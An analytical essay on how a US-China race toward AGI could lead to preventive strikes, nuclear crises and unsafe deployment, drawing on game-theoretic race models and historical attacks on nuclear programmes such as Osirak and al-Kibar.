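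Distance offers less safety than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases, including a base more than 4,000 kilometres from the front, using more than 100 drones it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, yet Russia responded with conventional attacks. However, the two countries had been fighting a full-scale war for three years, and Russia was already attacking Ukrainian cities. A Chinese drone attack on Virginia in peacetime would be a far greater shock, and an American president would be under enormous pressure to retaliate against Chinese territory.

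The table suggests that such an attack would gain little by itself. If the leader were six months from AGI, destroying 90 per cent of its chips would delay it by about five months. That would require hitting dozens of large sites. Hitting only the leading laboratory's main site would be easier, but the government could give that laboratory chips from elsewhere. To gain more than a few months, the attacker would also have to keep destroying new data centres as they opened or cut off the chip supply, which would mean fighting a war.

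### What Stokes recommends

Jacob Stokes published his report for CNAS almost six months after the first strikes in the Gulf. Its nine recommendations include the scenario exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project and diplomatic channels with China with AGI on the agenda. Stokes thinks the United States and China have to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination, since neither unrestrained competition nor wholehearted cooperation is realistic.

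Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough. Officials would compare diplomacy, espionage, cyber attacks and military strikes, including strikes before China had AGI. They would have to choose targets and weapons and consider whether an attack would lead to a general war. At an online event after publication, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should also work out what intelligence they would need to justify acting.

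Some headlines made this sound like a call to start bombing, most clearly *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026). Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Stokes also considers sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and writes that cyber attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins).

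William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them later "would be the height of recklessness". He warned that it could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. His argument is a strong objection to strikes but a weaker one to an exercise, which might well persuade officials never to attempt a strike.

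Planning also has risks. The United States currently leads the race, so any principle that would justify an American strike on a Chinese project close to AGI would justify a Chinese strike on an American project first. Chinese officials can also read the report, and if they respond by scattering their projects or hiding them in military sites, American intelligence will find it harder to tell how close China is to AGI, which the planners would need to know.

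### Nuclear threats

A nuclear threat stops an AI project only if the leader takes it seriously enough to comply. Such a threat is hard to make credible, because a country that carried it out would probably be destroyed itself. China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would have to abandon a long-standing policy to make the threat openly.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a more believable kind of threat in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A state can start a crisis that might get out of hand, and let the other side decide whether the risk is worth running. Suppose nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 to each side, and a confrontation has a 1 per cent chance of causing it. Each side's expected loss from the confrontation is then 10. The leader should give way if it values AGI at 5, but not if it values AGI at 20. The runner-up should start the confrontation only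 if stopping the leader is worth more than 10 to it. If both sides think their independence is at stake, both may keep going, and each step adds to the danger.

*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) simulates nuclear escalation in a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay and Peters, who work with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, ran 100 simulations in each of four scenarios, with the language model GPT-5.1 playing both sides. In the basic scenario, China used nuclear weapons first in about 15 per cent of runs and the United States in about 5 per cent, but only 2 per cent ended in catastrophic escalation. China won 32 per cent of runs and the United States 21 per cent.

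In the scenario where the United States used nuclear weapons early against the invasion force, a general strategic exchange followed in 13.7 per cent of cases. In another, China struck the American base on Guam with a nuclear weapon. The United States could do better there by continuing to fight with conventional weapons only, which denied China both a victory and a reason to strike again.

These percentages deserve little confidence. A single model controls both governments, so they can't misread each other as two real governments can, and its instructions included the theory of limited nuclear war that the results appear to support. A rate of 13.7 per cent is also impossible in exactly 100 runs. Keay and Peters recommend that the United States expand its arsenal of non-strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in a regional war, and consider using them first. No scenario involves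 a race for AGI. The most interesting result is the restraint after the strike on Guam, which goes against the usual assumption that a state has to respond in kind.

### Whether AI could find hidden nuclear weapons

A safe first strike would require finding the nuclear weapons a rival hides in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI might make this easier by combining satellite images, radar, intercepted messages and underwater recordings much faster than human analysts can. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making hidden arsenals easier to destroy. China would have particular reason to worry because it has fewer warheads than the United States and its submarines are relatively noisy.

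Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, two of the guests Rodriguez interviewed, accept that AI could help with targeting but think that physics and countermeasures severely limit what it can do. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so a satellite can't photograph a submarine far below the surface. Sound travels further, but layers of warm and cold water bend it, and a quiet submarine may be hardly louder than the sea around it. AI can pick a faint signal out of noise only if the signal reaches a sensor.

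If each underwater sensor could detect a quiet submarine up to 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, and watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take roughly 3,200 sensors. If AI doubled the range to 20 kilometres, about 800 would be enough, but the country searching for submarines would still have to place them and keep them working in waters that its rival patrols.

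Mobile launchers are easier to see but can move after a satellite has seen them. A launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen by the time a missile arrived half an hour later. If one warhead disables launchers within 4 kilometres, covering that circle would take at least (20 ÷ 4)² = 25 warheads. Launchers often have to keep to roads, which lowers this number, and missiles that could change course in flight would lower it much further. The defender could respond with tunnels, decoys and false radio signals, and could use AI to learn which of its habits revealed where its launchers were.

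There is therefore a strong technical case that a first strike could not reliably destroy submarines, and a weaker one for land-based launchers under constant surveillance. But fear of such a strike could destabilise the last stage of the race even if no one could carry it out. A government that thinks a rival may soon find its weapons might prepare to launch as soon as its radars show incoming missiles, or allow more officers to fire without orders. Both measures would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

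### Visible armies and hidden hackers

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that building up hard power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, because everyone could see it. There is good reason to expect the same outside the game, since a government that sees its rival building ships can build its own or begin talks. American and Soviet negotiators could agree limits on missile launchers partly because each side could count the other's by satellite.

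However, seeing an army grow does not reveal what it is for. In early 2022, commercial satellites showed Russian forces surrounding much of Ukraine, and many governments still doubted that Russia would invade. Visible growth can also encourage an early attack, because a side that can tell it will be weaker in three years has a clear reason to fight before then. Some military force is hidden, such as the drones that came out of trucks near Russian air bases.

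Keay and Peters offer slight support for the idea that visible strength can calm a crisis. China was the first to use nuclear weapons in about 15 per cent of their simulated wars, but in only about 10 per cent when the United States had more nuclear weapons near Taiwan. However, each simulation began with those weapons already in place, so China could not respond by building more of its own in the preceding years. The danger of an arms race lies in that response.

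The comparison also depends on whether one counts sudden shifts or major wars. Suppose that hidden cyber power causes a sudden shift in 40 per cent of endgames, and that 5 per cent of those shifts lead to a major war. Suppose also that armies cause a shift in only 10 per cent of endgames, but that 30 per cent of those shifts lead to a major war. Cyber power then destabilises four times as many endgames, but armies cause a major war in 3 per cent of endgames and cyber power in only 2 per cent. The facilitators' finding could therefore be right about how often crises happen but a poor guide to which ones governments should fear most.

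### Why fighting makes an unsafe deployment more likely

Fighting gives a developer less time to make its system safe. For example, the leading developer's AI might have a 70 per cent chance of being safe if deployed today and a 90 per cent chance after six months of testing. In peacetime it should test, but during a war an attack might destroy the project before testing ends. If the chance of that is 8 per cent a month, the project has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving the six months, and the chance that it both survives and proves safe is 0.61 × 0.9, or 55 per cent. A developer that regards defeat as no better than an accident will therefore deploy today, raising the risk of an unsafe system from 10 to 30 per cent. With these numbers, it will deploy immediately if the monthly risk of destruction is above about 4 per cent.

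A war also makes the six months less productive. Safety researchers need chips to run their tests, and after a strike they would have to compete for the remaining chips with engineers trying to finish the system. Some staff might be dead or evacuated. A government that had moved the project to a secret military site would probably exclude outside evaluators. Its generals would want the system connected to weapons and communications before anyone fully understood its behaviour. The runner-up would face the same pressures, perhaps having done less safety research.

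A very destructive attack could instead prevent deployment by leaving the leader without enough chips or electricity. Limited strikes are more dangerous in this respect. They would give the leader a reason to hurry, and if its data centres were as spread out as Amazon's were in March 2026, it would still have a working model and other places to run it.

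## How long-running tension turns into a sudden crisis

The United States and China have distrusted each other over AI for years without fighting about it. That distrust could help explain why a crisis happened, but not why it happened in a particular week. *Tipping Points* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissive causes, which make a crisis more likely, from immediate causes, which set it off. The Cold War rivalry was a permissive cause of the Cuban missile crisis, but it does not explain why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 or why Kennedy responded with an ultimatum and a naval blockade. Similarly, China's growing strength and America's ties to Taiwan had caused tension long before the Taiwan crisis of 1995–96. Chen and colleagues trace its outbreak in July 1995 to politics inside the Chinese Communist Party, which gave President Jiang Zemin a reason to take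 a hard line.

In an AI race, the underlying cause of a crisis would be years of mistrust, which Intelligence Rising represents with a falling stability score. The trigger might be leaked secret results, stolen model weights, an election or a breakthrough.

Researchers are better at recognising dangerous relationships than at predicting when they will break down. Chen and colleagues cite a model that identified 125 cases as likely to produce a dispute between states, but only 44 of them (35 per cent) did. Another model identified 134 cases with a low risk of war, and 132 stayed peaceful. Of the 30 cases it rated as high-risk, 13 led to war. Triggers are hard to predict partly because an opponent can prepare for a move it expects, so governments try to surprise each other. Chen and colleagues think it helps to know whether a leader would suffer at home for backing down. An election could therefore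 plausibly trigger a crisis even if nothing has changed in the AI laboratories.

### US-China tension over AI since 2022

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | It extends the restrictions to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers |
| March 2024 | American prosecutors charge a Chinese engineer with stealing AI secrets from Google |
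| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons; in the same month, a congressional commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI |
| December 2024 | The United States tightens its chip controls, and China bans exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases a model that rivals leading American ones, and Nvidia loses almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day |
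| April to July 2025 | The United States blocks sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, then says it will allow them again |
| October 2025 | China announces wider controls on rare earths, then suspends them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi meet |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales to China of the more powerful H200 chip |
| May 2026 | The two presidents discuss AI in Beijing |
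| June 2026 | The US Commerce Department issues an export-control directive covering a frontier AI model |
| December 2026 | American agencies reveal that AI companies have found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography |

Language about the AI race has often been harsher than policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI warning the American government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In September 2026 Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him but concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

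Both governments backed down several times over these four years, so tension did not rise steadily. Neither country attacked the other, despite a theft, a change of American president and a Chinese breakthrough that surprised investors. Perhaps both governments will tolerate a great deal before they use force. Or perhaps neither believed that the other was close to a decisive advantage, in which case evidence of such an advantage might end the calm. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it.

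### Why slow pressure can cause an abrupt break

Each government has a threshold, a level of tension at which it would rather act than wait. Suppose tension starts at 20 on a scale of 0 to 100 and rises by 5 points a year. After six years it would reach 50, and the American government would take over its leading AI companies. That would add 15 points, raising tension past 60, the level at which China would blockade Taiwan. The blockade would add another 20, raising tension past 80, the level at which the United States would use force.

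For almost six years neither government acts. Then tension reaches 50, the United States takes over the companies, and tension jumps to 65. China is now past its threshold, so it begins the blockade, and tension rises to 85. The United States responds with force. The first two decisions added 35 points in perhaps a few weeks, after six years in which tension rose by 30. If China's threshold had been 70, the crisis would have stopped at 65. Nobody could have known from those six years whether it would stop there, and the governments might not have known their own thresholds.

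The same example shows the difference between the cause of a crisis and its trigger. A leak that adds 10 points in the first year would raise tension from 25 to 35 without starting the sequence. The same leak in the fourth year would raise tension from 40 to 50 and start the sequence two years early.

Fear alone can have a similar effect. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and every percentage point of risk it sees from its rival adds 0.8 points to its own chance of attacking. Each government's chance of attacking is then 5 + 4 + 3.2 + ... = 25 per cent. If each point added 0.5, the chance would be 10 per cent, and if it added 0.9, 50 per cent. A modest increase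 in nervousness can therefore make an attack much more likely.

### How defensive steps come to look offensive

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains how governments that want only to be safe can frighten each other. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

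The dilemma is milder when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. It is also milder when a state could survive being cheated by its rival, because it can then wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Most of these conditions are hard to meet with AI. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. And a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage will not think it is safe to wait.

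An AI company may keep its results secret to prevent theft, but then its rivals can't tell how far it has got. Secrecy also makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a company's new capabilities only after a delay. If the company secretly works at twice the agreed speed, it gets two months ahead before anyone can respond when the delay is two months, and eight months ahead when the delay is eight months. A longer delay therefore gives companies more reason to cheat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh also found that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain.

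The American government can defend chip export controls as a way to keep advanced computing out of China's armed forces, but Chinese officials might see them as an attempt to hold back their whole economy. The controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and if China depended less on factories in Taiwan, it would have less to lose from a war there. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He is responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much time as they are ahead of Chinese projects. A 12-month lead might therefore give American companies time to work carefully, but also make China think it has to act before that time runs out.

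A government might take over an AI company to protect its model weights or enforce safety rules. A rival government would see the country's best researchers move under state control, perhaps alongside the armed forces, and might take over its own companies in response. Each side would then lose much of what it now learns from the other's products and published research. The United States has not gone this far, but it has begun to treat models as strategic goods. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the official reason for the June 2026 directive was the cyber risk of making the model generally available. That is a sensible reason to restrict a model, but it also gives a rival reason to think the model might be useful as a weapon.

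Jervis gives an example of planners overlooking mutual restraint. In a 1903 memorandum, the British army considered whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The argument that America must race because China will has the same gap if it leaves out mutual restraint.

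### A model of the choice between speed and safety

Rivals can also make a race more dangerous without threatening each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

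A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and μ are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Each team will choose a safety level of 0.5. If one of them cut this to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 to it, so it would gain about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster would be one percentage point higher, reducing its expected payoff by 0.005. It therefore gains nothing by changing its choice.

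With *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ = *e*, each of five teams would choose only 0.2. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
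| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

Information about capability increases the danger because teams can see when they need to take risks. If every team's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.6 results in a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a theft cut the lead to 0.1 before the teams chose their safety levels, the chance would be 90 per cent. A late theft could therefore make the race far more dangerous even if nobody retaliated.

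Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let a weaker team win sometimes. They find that public information is safer than private information unless a small lead makes victory very likely. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. They quote Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But openness may backfire between close rivals who both think a small lead will decide the race.

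Neither model includes attacks, and both assume that teams calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

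The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players reacted more to each other than to the maximum. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen unsafely. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game, so a known last turn can't explain this behaviour.

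The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, which makes the findings tentative. The players were also risking their own winnings, with no danger to anyone else. Still, the effect of an opponent's last move fits the idea that one side's action can push the other past its threshold.

### How unlikely triggers add up

Crises could be common even if each trigger is unlikely. Suppose that any of five events could start one: a theft, a leak, an election, a breakthrough or an incident near Taiwan. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Over two years it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

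The result depends on whether the triggers are really independent and whether each of them leads to a crisis:

| Assumption | Crisis within one year | Crisis within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent triggers | 41% | 65% |
| One of the five leads only to talks | 34% | 57% |
| Any trigger has a 65% chance of leading only to talks | 16% | 30% |
| Triggers cluster in tense years | 28% | 48% |
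| All five triggers always happen together | 10% | 19% |

In the clustered case, one year in five is tense. Each trigger has a 40 per cent chance of happening in a tense year and a 2.5 per cent chance in other years, so the average is still 10 per cent. Clustering makes a crisis less likely in any given year, because several triggers often fall in the same year. But it raises the chance of three or more triggers in one year from about 1 per cent to 6 per cent. A government dealing with a theft, an election and a naval incident at once is more likely to make a serious mistake.

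The 65 per cent chance of talks comes from the high-risk cases that did not become disputes in the model Chen and colleagues cite. Those cases were not all triggers, so the figure is only a rough guide. Nobody knows the probability of any of these events. If each had had a 10 per cent chance of happening every year since October 2022, and any of them would have led to an attack, the chance of no attack by December 2026 would have been only about 11 per cent. The absence of an attack so far suggests that triggers are rarer or that most of them do not lead to force, though the risk could rise once the endgame begins.

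A longer endgame also makes a crisis more likely. With five independent triggers, the chance of a crisis starting would be 12 per cent within three months and 88 per cent within four years.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps sees the greatest danger in the long, uncertain period before AGI and compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner, governments would have less time to make such mistakes. Once it arrived, it might help them avoid others, for example by simulating how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

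Her argument holds only if rivals can see roughly how much progress the other side has made, perhaps from published tests and the size and electricity use of its computing clusters. She admits that a state open about its progress could lose out to one that hid it.

Miles Brundage, writing in the same RAND collection, thinks that unrestrained competition is the danger. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing of new models often lasted only days or weeks, while companies had sometimes held earlier models back for months. He expects armed forces to face similar pressure, which could lead to a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy and new ideas about deterrence, but AI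 could change the balance of power within weeks or months.

The trigger example helps show where Kreps and Brundage disagree. Shortening the dangerous period from four years to one would cut the chance of a crisis from 88 to 41 per cent if each trigger kept its 10 per cent chance per year. If the faster race raised each trigger's yearly chance above 34 per cent, the benefit would disappear. Both could be right, because delay could be dangerous even if hurrying makes each month much more dangerous.

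Recent events support Brundage's view on this point. Kreps wrote in 2025 that full AGI was probably 15 to 30 years away, while Lifland and colleagues now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. The race is moving faster than Kreps assumed, but gaps in METR's public report and secrecy around the cryptographic weaknesses suggest it has not become open in the way she hoped. Brundage also wants rivals to be able to check each other's work, so the two agree that governments need to see more, but they disagree about whether a race would allow that.

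## When states attacked rivals' nuclear programmes, and when they held back

No state has yet attacked another to stop it from building AGI. The nearest precedents come from nuclear weapons, which governments also expected to change the balance of power quickly. Leaders had to judge a rival's progress from incomplete intelligence, and they knew that an attack would be far more dangerous once the rival had a bomb. The same reactor can produce electricity, medical isotopes or plutonium for bombs, so its owner can deny any military purpose, just as the owner of a data centre can.

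The comparison fails in several ways. Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes, while competing companies run the leading AI projects. Bombs can destroy a reactor, but they cannot destroy a model if its developer keeps copies elsewhere. It is also easier to tell when a nuclear programme has succeeded. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris five days after the first Soviet test in 1949, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a state has AGI. Nearly all the states attacked were weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them.

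### How often states attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Serious consideration meant that a leader or cabinet-level official authorised an attack that never happened, asked another state to help with one, or argued for one in private. Generals' speeches and newspaper columns did not count. Fuhrmann and Kreps later analysed 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, most of which took place during wars already under way.

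Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes the main cases in which states attacked rivals' nuclear programmes or held back. The table groups them by attacker and target, so several raids by one state on another count as one case.

| Outcome, 1941–2007 | Attacker and target |
|---|---|
| Attack during a wider war or its aftermath | Allies on Germany; Iran on Iraq; Iraq on Iran; United States on Iraq; Iraq on Israel |
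| Attack in peacetime | Israel on Iraq; Israel on Syria |
| Calls or plans for an attack that never came | United States on Soviet Union; United States on China; Egypt on Israel; Soviet Union on China; Soviet Union on South Africa; Libya on Israel; India on Pakistan; Pakistan on India; South Korea on North Korea; United States on North Korea |

Outside wartime, there were 12 pairs of states in which one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear programme, and 2 of them (17 per cent) ended in an attack. Adding the Israeli and American attacks on Iran since 2025 makes it 4 of 14 (29 per cent). The share of all feared shifts in power that led to an attack must be lower, because many governments disliked a rival's nuclear programme but never considered bombing it. Nine states built nuclear weapons after the United States did, and no foreign air force bombed any of their nuclear plants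 before they succeeded.

But some of the ten pairs in the last row came close to an attack. Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks war between India and Pakistan would have been possible, perhaps likely, if she had gone ahead.

### What predicted an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had fought before, a highly autocratic country, or one whose foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. A history of violence between the two countries was close to a precondition for an actual attack. Algeria was hostile to Israel and may have wanted the bomb, but the two had never fought a major war against each other, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

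*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) used this pattern to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. The forecast proved wrong in 2025, but the attack that year still fit the pattern, because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct attacks twice in 2024.

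The working-paper version of *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seemed to hold attackers back. Individual cases suggest otherwise. American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because they feared the military consequences, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. There were so few attacks that a statistical analysis could easily miss a real effect. The published study also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

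If the same pattern held in an AI race, the United States would be more likely to consider attacking China than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. Every country without nuclear weapons that was attacked was undemocratic, including Iraq and Syria, while democracies such as Britain, France and India built their bombs without being attacked. This is another reason to doubt that the danger comes mainly from the runner-up.

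### The American monopoly and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, so that period is the closest precedent for a state reaching AGI first. If Burdette and Demelash are right that a monopolist has the strongest motive for preventive war, the United States should have been tempted to start one, and some Americans were. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat.

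President Truman never attacked the Soviet nuclear programme. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and did not know where all the Soviet plants were. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was still time. The CIA's best guess for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

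The Soviet Union, the runner-up, did not attack either. Its spies stole the design of the US bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and its first bomb was a close copy. It was a fast follower, as Mueller suggests China might be with AGI.

Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic plants within a week. Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His moral objection may have been sincere, but the military option was also weak, so it is hard to know how much the objection mattered.

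### China in 1963–64 and 1969

President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would be much more aggressive. His officials considered sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. In July 1963 his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese programme or tolerate an American attack on it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

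A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the real balance of power, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have to fear American retaliation. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later. American officials no longer expected a large shift in power, so the commitment problem gave them much less reason to attack.

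Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme. After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear plants. Hints of a possible strike also appeared in the press. American officials signalled that they opposed a wider war. By then China had a small number of nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying them all.

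Moscow did not strike, but its threats had an effect. Frightened Chinese leaders left Beijing in October, and the two governments began border talks that month. China also moved closer to the United States, which Moscow did not want. A government can thus use the threat of a preventive attack to bargain, though it may push its rival towards another state.

The United States in 1963 and the Soviet Union in 1969 each sounded out the other about attacking China's nuclear programme. The Soviet Union also asked for American help against South Africa's programme, and Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union for help against Israel's. In all four cases, the country considering an attack failed to get support and held back. In an AI race between the United States and China, no third state of similar strength could refuse support in this way.

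### Iraq in 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned it, and the United States delayed a delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not strike back. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israel's own reactor, but they landed well away from it.

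Scholars still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress towards a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, and they believe the attack caused some delay. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), doubts this, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium.

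Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer goes further in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), arguing that the raid set off a far more determined effort to build a bomb. She cites newer evidence that Iraq had wanted the reactor mainly to gain expertise for a better one that inspectors would not monitor. After the raid, Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to work on the bomb, and by the time of the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was close to being able to make one. American bomber crews missed some of Iraq's nuclear plants in that war because they did not know the plants existed.

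A raid can delay a nuclear programme and still make a bomb more likely. Suppose a government has a 30 per cent chance of seriously trying to build one, and would succeed in eight years if it tried. A raid adds two years to the work but makes the government 90 per cent likely to try. The chance of a bomb within ten years triples. If the government would have tried anyway, the raid delays the bomb by two years. The dispute over Osirak is therefore mostly about what Saddam would have done without the raid, which historians cannot establish from documents.

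The Iraqi experience is a weaker warning against sabotaging an AI leader's project if the leader is already working as fast as possible, because it would have less room to increase its effort in response. But many AI companies still have to earn money and obey regulators, and an attack could persuade their government to fund a secret national project without those limits.

### Syria in 2007

Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help, and believed it would produce plutonium for bombs. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush later wrote that the Air Force "could destroy the target, no sweat", but he declined because he expected a severe backlash against bombing a country without warning. Israel attacked alone on 6 September 2007, before the reactor started operating.

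Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what had been there, and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to do nothing, because he had no public boast to answer. Few governments protested. This is the clearest success among the attacks, but conditions were unusually good for the attacker because Syria had only one important site, depended on foreign help and had something to hide.

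A covert attack on an AI project might allow the same kind of silence, but a developer that employs thousands of people and reports to investors would find it harder to hide the evidence.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the level normally used in weapons. About 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stockpile could supply about ten. American intelligence had concluded a few months earlier that Iran was not building a weapon. The Israeli government said Iran could build one very soon.

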